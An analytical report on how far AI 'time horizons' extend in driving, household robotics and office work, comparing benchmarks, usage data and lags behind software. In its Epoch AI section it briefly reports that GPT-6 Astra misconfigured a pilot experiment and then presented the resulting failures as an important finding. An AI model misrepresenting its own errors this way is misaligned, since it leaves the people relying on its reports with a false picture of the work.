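Injury crashes in the areas where Waymo operates look more frequent than all police-reported crashes nationally because city streets are more dangerous and the injury figure includes an estimate of unreported crashes.

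Combining Tesla's takeover data with Waymo's crash data would make the driving horizon jump more than a thousandfold, from 30 hours to 34,000, mostly because a rare event would replace a common one. The 50% standard gives equally odd results for people. The average driver's horizon is 5,300 hours, by which point half of such drivers would have crashed. At the 99% standard, it is 76 hours.

Connecting the two kinds of data requires knowing what share of takeovers prevented a crash. If Tesla's version 14.3 drove alone, it could match the average US driver only if fewer than about one in 170 critical takeovers had prevented a police-reported crash. Nobody has published that share for Tesla. In a 2020 paper, Waymo addressed the problem for its own cars by simulating what would have happened if the test driver had not intervened.

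Crash rates under human supervision don't show how safely the software would drive alone. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 for the average US driver, according to Electrek. But a person was watching the road and could prevent crashes that the software would have caused, so the FSD figure measures the driver and the software together. The safety researcher Koopman also points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the cars in Tesla's "US average" are more than 12 years old on average. Roth divides Tesla's 5.3 million miles by the distance between critical takeovers and gets 2,700 takeovers per major crash. That ratio doesn't count the crashes that takeovers prevented, so it can't show how the software would do alone either.

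Waymo's crash data show no sign of the recent speed-up in Tesla's takeover data. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at about 170 million miles, and the same reduction at 271 million. If its crash rate relative to people had halved over the last 100 million miles, the overall reduction would have risen to about 85%. Waymo may still have improved in ways that injury crashes don't capture. Nearly half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, which include those where another driver hits a Waymo from behind. Even a perfect driver would sometimes be hit from behind, so a horizon based on crashes can't keep doubling while people still drive most of the other cars.

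## Robots handling objects

Robots that pick up, carry and fold things have the least direct evidence of any field covered so far. Research groups publish many success rates, but they rarely time people doing the same tasks, and many of their tests cover only a few tasks of similar length, so few of the results can give a true time horizon. The usual substitute for human time is the length of a demonstration, a recorded example of the task that researchers use to train the robot.

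### Demonstrations without people

METR's July 2025 comparison used RLBench for robots. *RLBench* (James, Ma and Arrojo, 2019) presented 100 hand-designed tasks for a simulated robot, from reaching a target to opening an oven and putting a tray inside. METR used the length of the demonstrations on 18 of these tasks as the human completion time and took the models' scores from a public leaderboard.

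A motion planner (a program that calculates a path), rather than a person, produced those demonstrations by moving a simulated robot through a series of waypoints set by the task's designer. The length of a recording is therefore the time the robot takes, and a person might open the same door in a second or two. If the robot were always ten times slower than a person, the doubling time would still be right. But a demonstration can also be long just because the arm has far to travel, which doesn't make the task much harder.

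METR had no results for individual RLBench tasks, so it couldn't check whether failures were more common on tasks with longer demonstrations. It listed those results among the data it still wanted, and its summary of the findings gives no horizon for robots.

Demonstrations by people are better but still differ from ordinary human work, because the person usually operates the robot by remote control (teleoperation). *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) timed tasks such as folding a shirt when performed by a teleoperated robot, a robot controlled by a model, and a person. With such timings for many tasks, researchers could convert the length of a demonstration into the time a person would take without the robot.

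### Household chores in simulation

BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulated set of 1,000 everyday activities, and an annual contest, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, uses some of them. A two-armed mobile robot has to do chores such as carrying in groceries, cooking hot dogs or hanging pictures, and each one combines moving between places with handling several objects. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, give the main figures for both years:

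| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Average human demonstration | 6.6 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Time limit, as a multiple of average human time | 2 | 1.5 |
| Winner's full completion, hidden tests | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Winner's partial score, hidden tests | 26% | 68% |

The longest tasks of 2025 averaged 14 minutes, according to the winners' report, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025). The partial score is the share of a task's goal conditions that the robot meets. A team called The North Star won in 2026. A Huawei team of the same name came fourth in 2025 with 7.6%, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

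The new tasks in 2026 were slightly easier, at least for the second-place system, built by He and colleagues. On test layouts that the organizers had published, it completed 44% of attempts at the new tasks and 38% at the 50 old ones. The best 2025 entry had completed 14% on the published layouts of the old tasks, so the easier new tasks don't explain most of the improvement.

Results on hidden layouts are more reliable. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a system called A²-MEAS succeeded in 454 of 1,000 attempts (45.4%) on the published layouts. The entry of that name had a completion rate of only 32% on the hidden layouts, although it may have been a different version.

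Even the hidden tests cover only chores the robots have been trained on. Teams get 200 demonstrations of every task, and in 2025 the tests varied the starting positions of the objects and the robot but included no new tasks or unfamiliar kinds of object. By contrast, a person timed on METR's software tasks is seeing the task for the first time.

The demonstration lengths are also imperfect estimates of how long the chores take people. Operating a humanlike robot in simulation is awkward, so the recordings are longer than the same chores done by hand, and some continue after the task is complete. But when an operator failed at a step, the simulation went back to the start of that step, so the recordings leave out time lost to mistakes. Overall, they are probably much longer than people would need in their own kitchens.

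### Longer chores are not much harder

He and colleagues tested two ways of speeding up their robot's movements. On 60 of the 100 tasks, the robot completed at least one test layout both ways. Human demonstrations averaged 5.2 minutes for those tasks, which implies an average of about 6.8 minutes for the other 40.

With METR's usual slope of 0.6, making tasks a third longer would lower the success rate only from 50% to about 44%, so something other than length must explain most of why the robot did so much worse on the 40.

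The results for single tasks suggest that precision is often the obstacle. In 30 attempts at each task, the robot picked up the trash every time, attached a camera to a tripod twice and never managed to clean a trumpet. Larchenko and colleagues found in 2025 that tasks with no successes usually had one tricky step, which needed either great precision or a carefully followed sequence. Human operators often failed at some of the precise steps too. The researchers concluded that duration was not a fundamental obstacle, although longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong.

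The team's next report, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), compares failures on ten tasks across the two years. Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell from 13 to about 7, while those from clumsy handling stayed at around 30. Clumsy-handling failures may have held steady partly because the newer robot got far enough to attempt the difficult steps more often.

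### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models can now do some of these chores without any robot training. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra practice on training versions of a task and keep notes. In the test, it wrote short programs to control where the robot moved and when it gripped. On 14 tasks where their own trained model did badly, Astra's average partial score was 64%, versus 11% for that model.

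He et al. cite another team that gave Astra knowledge prepared from the demonstrations and had it attempt all 100 tasks once. Astra completed 37, not far behind the best specialized systems. Preparing for and attempting each task took an average of more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens.

In Larchenko and colleagues' tests, the simulation paused while Astra computed its next action, and a typical attempt took about 17 times as long as the simulated time. In a real kitchen, a pan would keep heating while the model computed, so these success rates may not carry over to physical robots.

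Practice helps more on some tasks than others. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) gave AI agents 128 practice episodes on each of six chores that earlier contest entries had struggled with. Partial scores on these chores ranged from 9% to 100% and averaged 46.5%.

Robots can fail at planning as well as at handling objects. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark focused on planning long household tasks. The best models tested, from the GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL families, met 59% of the goals but fully completed only 16% of the tasks.

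### Unfamiliar homes

Tests in real homes are closer to the work people want robots to do, but their results are harder to convert into time horizons. In April 2025, the startup Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in three homes that were not in its training data. According to *π0.5* (2025), the robot put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer, and many of the tasks took it two to five minutes. The scores are roughly the share of steps completed, averaged over ten trials, so they don't measure how often the robot finished a whole task.

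The company's tasks became longer in 2026. *MEM* (2026) describes a memory system that combines recent video with written notes on what the robot has already done. With it, a robot fetched the ingredients and cookware for recipes in kitchens it had not seen before. Another task was cleaning up a kitchen, which included washing dishes with soap and wiping the counters. These tasks required the robot to remember events for up to 15 minutes.

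The robot takes fifteen minutes, but a person could probably collect the same ingredients in a few. The samples are also small. Each version of the system had only ten attempts per task or recipe, so a robot with a true success rate of 50% could easily succeed anywhere from two to eight times.

Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.7, did some tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. It folded T-shirts with 80% success on a type of robot the company had no folding data for, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempts with that robot.

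The model still relied heavily on good instructions. One of the researchers said that success in an early air-fryer test rose from 5% to 95% after they spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task (BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*). Sergey Levine, a co-founder, said the robot could not make toast from a single command, but people could walk it through the steps. If someone plans a ten-minute job and breaks it into ten one-minute instructions, the robot has shown only that it can do one-minute tasks.

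### Task length, running time and speed

The length of a robot's shift doesn't measure the length of the tasks it can complete, because the robot may spend the shift repeating a short task. Physical Intelligence (2026) published a video of a robot packing customers' orders for a full shift with "96.4% autonomy" at a site run by its partner Ultra. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives a rate of 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds. At that rate, an eight-hour shift would consist of about 1,300 short tasks.

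Mean time between failures, the measure used for driving, would suit this work better, but the 96.4% autonomy figure isn't enough to calculate it. If that figure is a share of working time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That could be 35 interventions of 30 seconds, one every 14 minutes, or more than 200 interventions of five seconds, one every two or three minutes.

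The same problem affects the 92% figure for a laundry-folding robot in a San Francisco laundromat, where remote workers step in when needed. Weave, the company that runs the robot, also reports that adding its own data to the model's early training halved interventions per load, which is a more useful comparison.

A robot's speed doesn't count toward its horizon either. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) includes results for a towel-folding robot with a limit of two minutes per towel. A better training method raised its success rate from 62% to 99.4% and its speed from 18 to 32 attempts an hour. Most people can fold a towel in well under two minutes, so the limit overstates the human time. The original study didn't report how many trials the success rates were based on.

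Robots can complete tasks faster than people demonstrating them by remote control. On the 60 tasks that He and colleagues used to compare speed, successful runs with the faster method averaged 3.5 minutes, compared with 5.2 minutes for the demonstrations. Because the people were operating a robot remotely, this doesn't show that the robot is faster than someone doing the chore by hand. Speed can still affect a measured horizon, because a slow robot may reach the time limit before it finishes.

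### What a successful video can hide

Physical Intelligence illustrates its memory system with videos of a robot making a grilled cheese sandwich, collecting ingredients and cleaning a kitchen. These show that the robot can do the tasks, but not how often it succeeds. The packing video covers only one shift, and nothing indicates how typical that shift was.

The BEHAVIOR results indicate how much selection can matter. The system built by He and colleagues completed about 41% of its attempts. Taking the best result for each test layout from all their earlier runs raised the figure to 79.5%. A team whose robot succeeds in two out of five attempts could therefore have a successful video for four out of five layouts.

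Counting the tasks a robot has completed at least once can also hide how often it fails. A²-MEAS completed 88 of the 100 tasks at least once on the published layouts, but failed more than half of its attempts. The 2025 runner-up completed 22 of 50 tasks at least once, according to *Openpi Comet* (2025), but its success rate on the hidden layouts was only 11%.

### A horizon of a few minutes

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is the best basis for a rough horizon because it has many tasks, demonstrations by people and full completion rates. The table below applies METR's shortcut for overall scores to the winning results, treating every task as if it had the average length:

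| Assumed slope (β) | 2025 horizon | 2026 horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 seconds | 4.8 minutes | 1.6 months |
| 0.6 | 41 seconds | 5.4 minutes | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 2.1 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 9 months |

The 2026 horizon is about five minutes whatever the slope, because the winner's score was close to 50%. That is the time a person needs when operating a robot remotely. If the same chores take a third as long by hand, the horizon is a little under two minutes.

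It is also the horizon of a system built for these particular tasks. The base model that He and colleagues trained on all the tasks together completed 21% of attempts. Much of the rise to 41% came from extra training for groups of tasks and for single skills, such as picking up objects, and from choosing settings for each task. At a slope of 0.6, the base model's horizon would be about 1.3 minutes of remote operation or, with the same adjustment, less than half a minute of work by hand.

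The results therefore support an estimate of under half a minute to about five minutes for familiar chores in simulation. There is no comparable estimate for unfamiliar homes, because the 80% success rate for folding T-shirts is for one short task on a new robot, and the longer household tests don't include human completion times.

The growth rate is much less certain than the 2026 level because it depends on the 2025 score, which was so far below 50% that the assumed slope can change the estimated 2025 horizon by a factor of more than 70. On the 50 tasks common to both years, comparing the best 2025 entry with He and colleagues' system gives a doubling time of five to six months at a slope of 0.6, or 11 months at 1.2. Two contests a year apart can't establish a trend, and part of the gain may come from teams learning how to tune their systems for this contest. Larchenko and colleagues, who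 won in 2025 with four versions of their model, used a single version for all the tasks in 2026. Their partial score on the original 50 tasks rose only from 26% to 37%.

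## Office and professional work

METR's July 2025 comparison covered cars and robots but almost no white-collar work outside software. The closest benchmark was OSWorld, whose tasks use office programs but take a person about two minutes. Lawyers, accountants and managers do much longer tasks that software usually can't grade, so the comparison offered little evidence about their jobs.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of office and professional work, GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expected scores to rise as AI became more useful, but thought a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks were too self-contained. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval, while AI's economic effects remained muted.

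A 50% win rate against experts on GDPval doesn't show what length of task a model can complete, so it can't be converted into a time horizon. The benchmark compares a model's work with an expert's, and an expert compared with an equally good colleague would win about half the time whether the tasks took five minutes or a week.

The Remote Labor Index is easier to convert. It consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and a project counts as completed if human evaluators find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best completion rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, partly because of better agent software. At a slope (β) of 0.6, the horizon would have doubled 3.3 times, however long the typical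 project is. But nobody knows whether 0.6 is right for freelance projects, and the largest study of professional work found a very different slope.

### Workers rate AI on thousands of tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, about 63% of the catalog. GPT-5 then wrote short examples of these tasks, each with all the information needed to do it. For each example, five models from a pool of 41 wrote answers of up to 700 words. All 41 came out between June 2023 and August 2025.

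People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person, with a median of 2.75 hours. The study collected 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

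Answers scored 7 or higher 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in human time, or 0.08 per doubling, compared with about 0.6 per doubling on METR's software tasks. The table compares success rates from the fitted curve with those from a steeper curve that passes through the same point at one hour.

| Human time | Worker-rated tasks (β = 0.08) | Steeper curve (β = 0.6) |
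|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 22% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 7% |

Mertens and colleagues found a "rising tide" of progress, with newer models doing better at tasks of every length by about the same amount. They contrast this with a "crashing wave", or progress along a steep curve, in which models go from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding within a short time. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in spring 2024 to 70% by the third quarter of 2025. For tasks of between 5 minutes and 24 hours, success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

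### What a flat curve does to the horizon

It is possible to calculate a 50% horizon from these results, but the answer depends almost entirely on how good the work has to be:

| Standard | Answers that meet it | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable without edits (7 or higher) | 60% | about 100 hours |
| At least as good as an average worker's (8 or higher) | 49.7% | 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker's (9) | 27% | 0.2 seconds |

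A horizon of 100 hours for an average of 41 models, many of them small, is hard to reconcile with the 3.6 hours METR measured for GPT-5 on software, and 0.2 seconds is implausibly short. Both figures come from extending a nearly flat line until it crosses 50%, so small errors move the crossing point a long way. Raising every success rate near the 50% point by one percentage point would lengthen the horizon by about 40%, compared with only 5% if the slope were 0.6.

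Other success rates give equally strange results. On this curve, a model that completes 70% of 1.5-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of about 2,000 hours, or a working year. Yet Mertens and colleagues found that the 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes during the period they studied.

The doubling time has the same problem. Going from 60% to 70% raises the log-odds by 0.44. With a slope of 0.08, that is more than five doublings in 15 months, and Mertens and colleagues put the doubling time at 2.7 months. With a slope of 0.6, the same improvement would be less than one doubling, and the doubling time would be about 20 months. So we can't conclude from the 2.7-month figure that AI is advancing faster in office work than in software.

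The study's results for stricter standards show that the doubling time can be misleading. It was 1.6 months for answers better than an average worker's, the shortest of the three standards, but halving the failure rate at that standard would take 3.2 to 4.5 years, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years for acceptable answers. Mertens and colleagues prefer to describe progress as a rise in success rates, which is the better choice for a curve this flat. They project that by 2030 the best models will give acceptable answers 88–97% of the time on most of these tasks, but regard this as an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at the same pace.

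### Why length mattered so little

When Mertens and colleagues applied their method to METR's software results, the log-odds of success fell by 1.08 for each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans, four times as steeply as in their own survey. Even this slope is shallow, at 0.33 per doubling, probably because the method fits one curve to weak and strong models together. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the result.

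Errors in the raters' time estimates would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. When METR checked estimates for its own tasks, 80% were within a factor of four, so errors that large seem unlikely. Mertens and colleagues think a more important reason is that METR's tasks have fairly definite answers, while much office work can be done acceptably in many ways.

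But the type of work can't be the only reason, because the curve was nearly as flat for computer and mathematical occupations (0.29 per tenfold increase) as for all occupations together. The test format probably contributed. A report that takes a worker a week may require days of finding documents, asking colleagues and waiting for replies. In the survey, the prompt already contained the necessary information, and the model only had to write a few hundred words. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that this format leaves out repeated interaction with other people, as well as work with files and software. If the format removes more of the difficulty from longer tasks, the curve will be flatter than it would be on the job.

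The raters also judged the answers only by reading them, so a plausible plan with a hidden flaw could earn a 7 and fail in practice.

### Horizons from everyday use

AI companies can see how their models perform on the work people bring to them, and Anthropic publishes such data in its Economic Index. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the January 2026 edition analyzed one million Claude.ai conversations and one million transcripts from Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. Claude itself estimated how long the tasks would take a person and judged whether it had succeeded.

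Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) found that success fell as tasks got longer. The task length at which AI succeeded half the time was about 3.5 hours for the API and 19 hours for Claude.ai, compared with METR's figure of about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Part of the difference is that people on Claude.ai can split a long job into parts, correct a mistake and ask again, so the model gets credit for a task that a person partly planned and checked. API requests more often come from a program, with nobody there to step in.

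Users also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. METR gives every model the same tasks, including ones it will fail, but people stop asking Claude to do a job once they learn it does that job badly. Suppose people are six times as likely to bring Claude a task it can do as one of the same length that it can't. At every length, the odds of success would then be six times as high as for a random sample of tasks, which adds 1.79 to the log-odds. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, that adds three doublings to the horizon, so a model with a true horizon of 2 hours would appear to have one of 16 hours. If people are especially choosy about long tasks, which take longer to redo, the curve also becomes flatter and the apparent horizon even longer.

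Nobody has measured how selective Claude's users are about the tasks they give it, but their experience seems to affect how often they succeed. PPC Land reports that in data from February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even on the same types of task and with the same model. A horizon estimated from usage data therefore describes the model together with its users. It is useful for estimating how much work people get done with Claude, but it can't show how well Claude would do on tasks picked at random.

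OpenAI's data on its own staff come closer to METR's measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its researchers use coding agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that the agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
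| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we take the geometric midpoint of each range, these figures imply a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The slope was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October, close to METR's, so success can fall steeply with length on real work too. Among the results for professional work, this horizon is the most credible because it is close to the lengths of the tasks. But it covers only research and coding at an AI company, and only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If they handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, the true growth was faster. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

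On METR's new software tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a work week, nearly 20 times as long as OpenAI's October figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds even larger gaps when comparing 80% horizons. For the same models, estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam concludes that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do at work.

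The direction of that gap is believable, but its size is doubtful. The longer horizons are estimates from a general index of AI ability, not METR measurements. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as stated, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks people assign are impossible, a model must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. At a slope of 0.6, that alone cuts the 80% horizon to about a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon only to about two-thirds.

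### Work that is hard to check

Even the OpenAI data come mostly from work in which someone can soon tell whether the code runs or the experiment finished. The new task set that Kinniment and colleagues presented in November 2026 also tested judgment. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

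Neither result can be expressed as a horizon. When a model never succeeds, its log-odds of success are minus infinity, so one can calculate only an upper limit on its horizon. Suppose a researcher needs 40 hours to produce a good design, and a model has produced 20 designs, all useless. The model's true success rate is then probably below 14%, which would put its horizon below about five hours at a slope of 0.6. To calculate a horizon for the philosophical arguments, one would first have to decide how close a score must be to count as correct.

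Human time may also be the wrong measure of difficulty for such work. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, doubts that interpersonal or scientific difficulty can be converted into time. A researcher with poor judgment could spend an extra month on an evaluation without making it useful. Similarly, an AI system could do weeks of programming and still fail at a judgment that takes an expert ten minutes, so no single horizon would describe both.

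Epoch AI tested six models on work its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results against the standards they would apply to an employee (*We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. In November, Epoch AI repeated the trial with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

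The 65% is a partial score, like those on OSWorld 2.0, not a success rate. Hong and colleagues write that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human had submitted it. The success rate is therefore zero, which again is not enough to estimate a time horizon.

The mistakes were often errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

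Epoch AI had also removed one task from the set, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the set difficult, but a success rate of zero on the remaining tasks can then hide progress. To estimate a horizon, Epoch AI would have to keep the solved tasks, record how long its staff take on each task, and count as successes only work that they would accept without changes.

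## Why horizons differ so much between fields

The best available estimates of the 50% time horizon run from under a minute for household robots to about a work week for software. They come from different dates, and some are much more reliable than others:

| Field | Best estimate | Date | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 40 hours | November 2026 | Moderate: most human times are estimates |
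| Cybersecurity | 3–10 hours, depending on the token budget | Early 2026 | Fairly good: two groups found similar growth |
| Research and coding inside OpenAI | 2.2 hours | October 2026 | Moderate: staff chose which tasks to hand over |
| Computer use | 40–75 minutes | September 2026 | Low: assumed slope |
| Household robots, familiar chores in simulation | 0.5–5 minutes | 2026 | Low: assumed slope, remote-controlled demonstrations |
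| Driving, Tesla's critical takeovers | 30 hours | Mid-2026 | Low: volunteers' data |
| Programming contests | at least 2.5–5.8 hours | September 2025 | Low: based on one perfect score |
| Contest mathematics and science questions | 50–200 minutes | Mid-2025 | Out of date: the exams are now too easy |
| Long videos | none | | Video length is a poor guide to difficulty |
| Other office work | none | | Success hardly depends on length, or is zero |

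### Turning gaps into lags

A gap between two fields is easier to picture as a lag, the number of months by which one horizon trails the other:

lag = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon ÷ shorter horizon)

For example, the 50-fold gap that METR found for computer use equals 23 months of progress if horizons double every four months, but more than three years at the original doubling time of seven months. The table below uses 3.6 months, the recent doubling time for software that Faisal reported.

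| Field compared with software | Gap | Doublings | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (Claude Opus 4.6 in both) | 4-fold | 1.9 | 7 months |
| Research and coding inside OpenAI | 18-fold | 4.2 | 15 months |
| Computer use | 32–60-fold | 5.0–5.9 | 18–21 months |
| Household robots | 480–4,800-fold | 8.9–12.2 | 32–44 months |

The gap in the cybersecurity row could be anywhere from less than twofold to twentyfold, because Cotra gave Opus 4.6's software horizon a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

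These lags also depend on the assumption that the trailing field will grow as fast as software does now. Software's own horizon took about 42 months to grow from 3.5 minutes, with the first GPT-4, to a work week, with GPT-6 Astra, whereas the formula gives 34 months.

For driving, the formula gives a lag of only six weeks, since 30 hours is three-quarters of 40. That result is meaningless, because a 30-hour driving horizon means a car has an even chance of driving for 30 hours without incident, and nobody would say that a car with that record drives nearly as well as Astra programs.

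### How much of a gap could be measurement error

A horizon can change severalfold depending on whose times are used. METR timed newcomers on its software tasks, while the annotators of SWE-bench Verified estimated how long an engineer who knew the code would need, often several times less. For contest mathematics, METR at least tried to choose a contestant about as skilled as the people whose times it used elsewhere. For cybersecurity, Sean Peters used the times of elite competitors, which probably explains much of the tenfold gap he found.

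ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is the best guide to the size of such errors. In it, a systematic error in human times changed software horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 but hardly changed the doubling time. Ordinary uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%.

If one field's human times were too long by a factor of 2.3 and another's too short by the same factor, the gap between them would be wrong by a factor of 5.3. A critic writing in Transformer objects that benchmarks in different fields share many of the same faults, such as human times guessed by annotators. These faults weaken the evidence for each horizon, but a fault that affects two fields equally doesn't change the gap between them.

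Another source of error is that METR adjusted for human failures in some fields but not in software. ErnestScribbler estimates that adjusting for them would lengthen software horizons by less than half. This would slightly widen software's lead over computer use, so the missing adjustment can't explain that lead.

A bigger problem with human failures is that people fail more often in some fields than in others, so a 50% success rate can be close to human performance or far below it. According to Epoch AI, METR's human testers completed nearly all of the 4-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour ones, partly because their pay rewarded giving up early. A model with a one-hour software horizon was therefore roughly as reliable on one-hour tasks as the people METR had hired. By contrast, a self-driving car that crashed on half of its one-hour trips would crash thousands of times as often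 as the average driver.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026) replaces the 50% standard with the task length at which a model and METR's human testers are equally reliable. By that measure, software horizons doubled every 1.9 months rather than every 6.8 months. The choice of standard therefore matters a lot, but nobody has applied this one to enough fields to redo the whole comparison between them.

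The slope adds little error when scores are near 50%, but much more when they are far from it. Comparing horizons at different success rates is riskier still. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. AISI's cybersecurity figures are 80% horizons, so converting them to 50% horizons with METR's usual ratio could introduce a large error.

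Measurement error alone could therefore explain a gap of up to about fivefold. It could explain a tenfold or twentyfold gap if several errors pointed the same way, for example if one field also had a much smaller token budget. A 50-fold gap probably reflects a real difference in ability, though strict grading may explain part of the gap in computer use, where a single wrong detail fails an hour-long task. The gap between software and household robots is far too large for such errors to explain.

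Even an accurate gap in horizons can exaggerate a gap in difficulty. Fithian found that software tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes. In early 2025, horizons were around 2 minutes for computer use and 100 minutes for software. That is a gap of 5.6 doublings, 3.9 of which fall between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty in computer use also rises little over a similar range, which nobody has tested, computer use was closer behind software than the 50-fold gap suggested, and the rapid rise in its horizon since then is less surprising.

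### A gap as a difference in failure rates

The differences that remain can be expressed as differences in how often AI systems fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. As with a car that has a constant rate of takeovers, this gives:

50% time horizon = ln 2 ÷ failure rate per human-minute

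If an AI is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its horizon is a half-life, and a field with a horizon 50 times shorter has a failure rate 50 times higher. A 40-hour horizon corresponds to about a 1 in 3,500 chance of failing in each minute, a one-hour horizon to about 1 in 87, and a five-minute horizon to about 1 in 8.

Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. Doubling a task's length therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

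The half-life model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured figure was about 25%. Ord judged that the half-life curve fit METR's results roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer parameter, though he had not tested this formally.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains horizons in terms of steps. If every step must succeed, the number of steps an agent can complete half the time is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step. A field can therefore have a short horizon because agents make more errors per step, or because each minute of human work involves more steps.

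Computer use shows both effects. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that agents took about 30 steps on an original OSWorld task, which took people about two minutes, or about 15 steps per minute of human time. On the new tasks, which typically take people 1.6 hours, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls, or about three per minute. Combined with the rough time horizons for computer use, these rates imply horizons of about 25 steps in early 2025 and 130 to 250 steps in September 2026. Errors per step would have fallen by a factor of 5 to 10, while the horizon in human time grew by a factor of 24 to 44. This split is rough because the step counts come from different agents and one tool call can contain several actions, but it suggests that much of the growth came from tasks with fewer steps per minute of human time.

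### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

Ord changed his mind about the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

chance of success = e^(−(t ÷ s)^k)

Here t is human time and s sets the scale. The shape, k, determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's original model, and falls if k is below 1. In that case, an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

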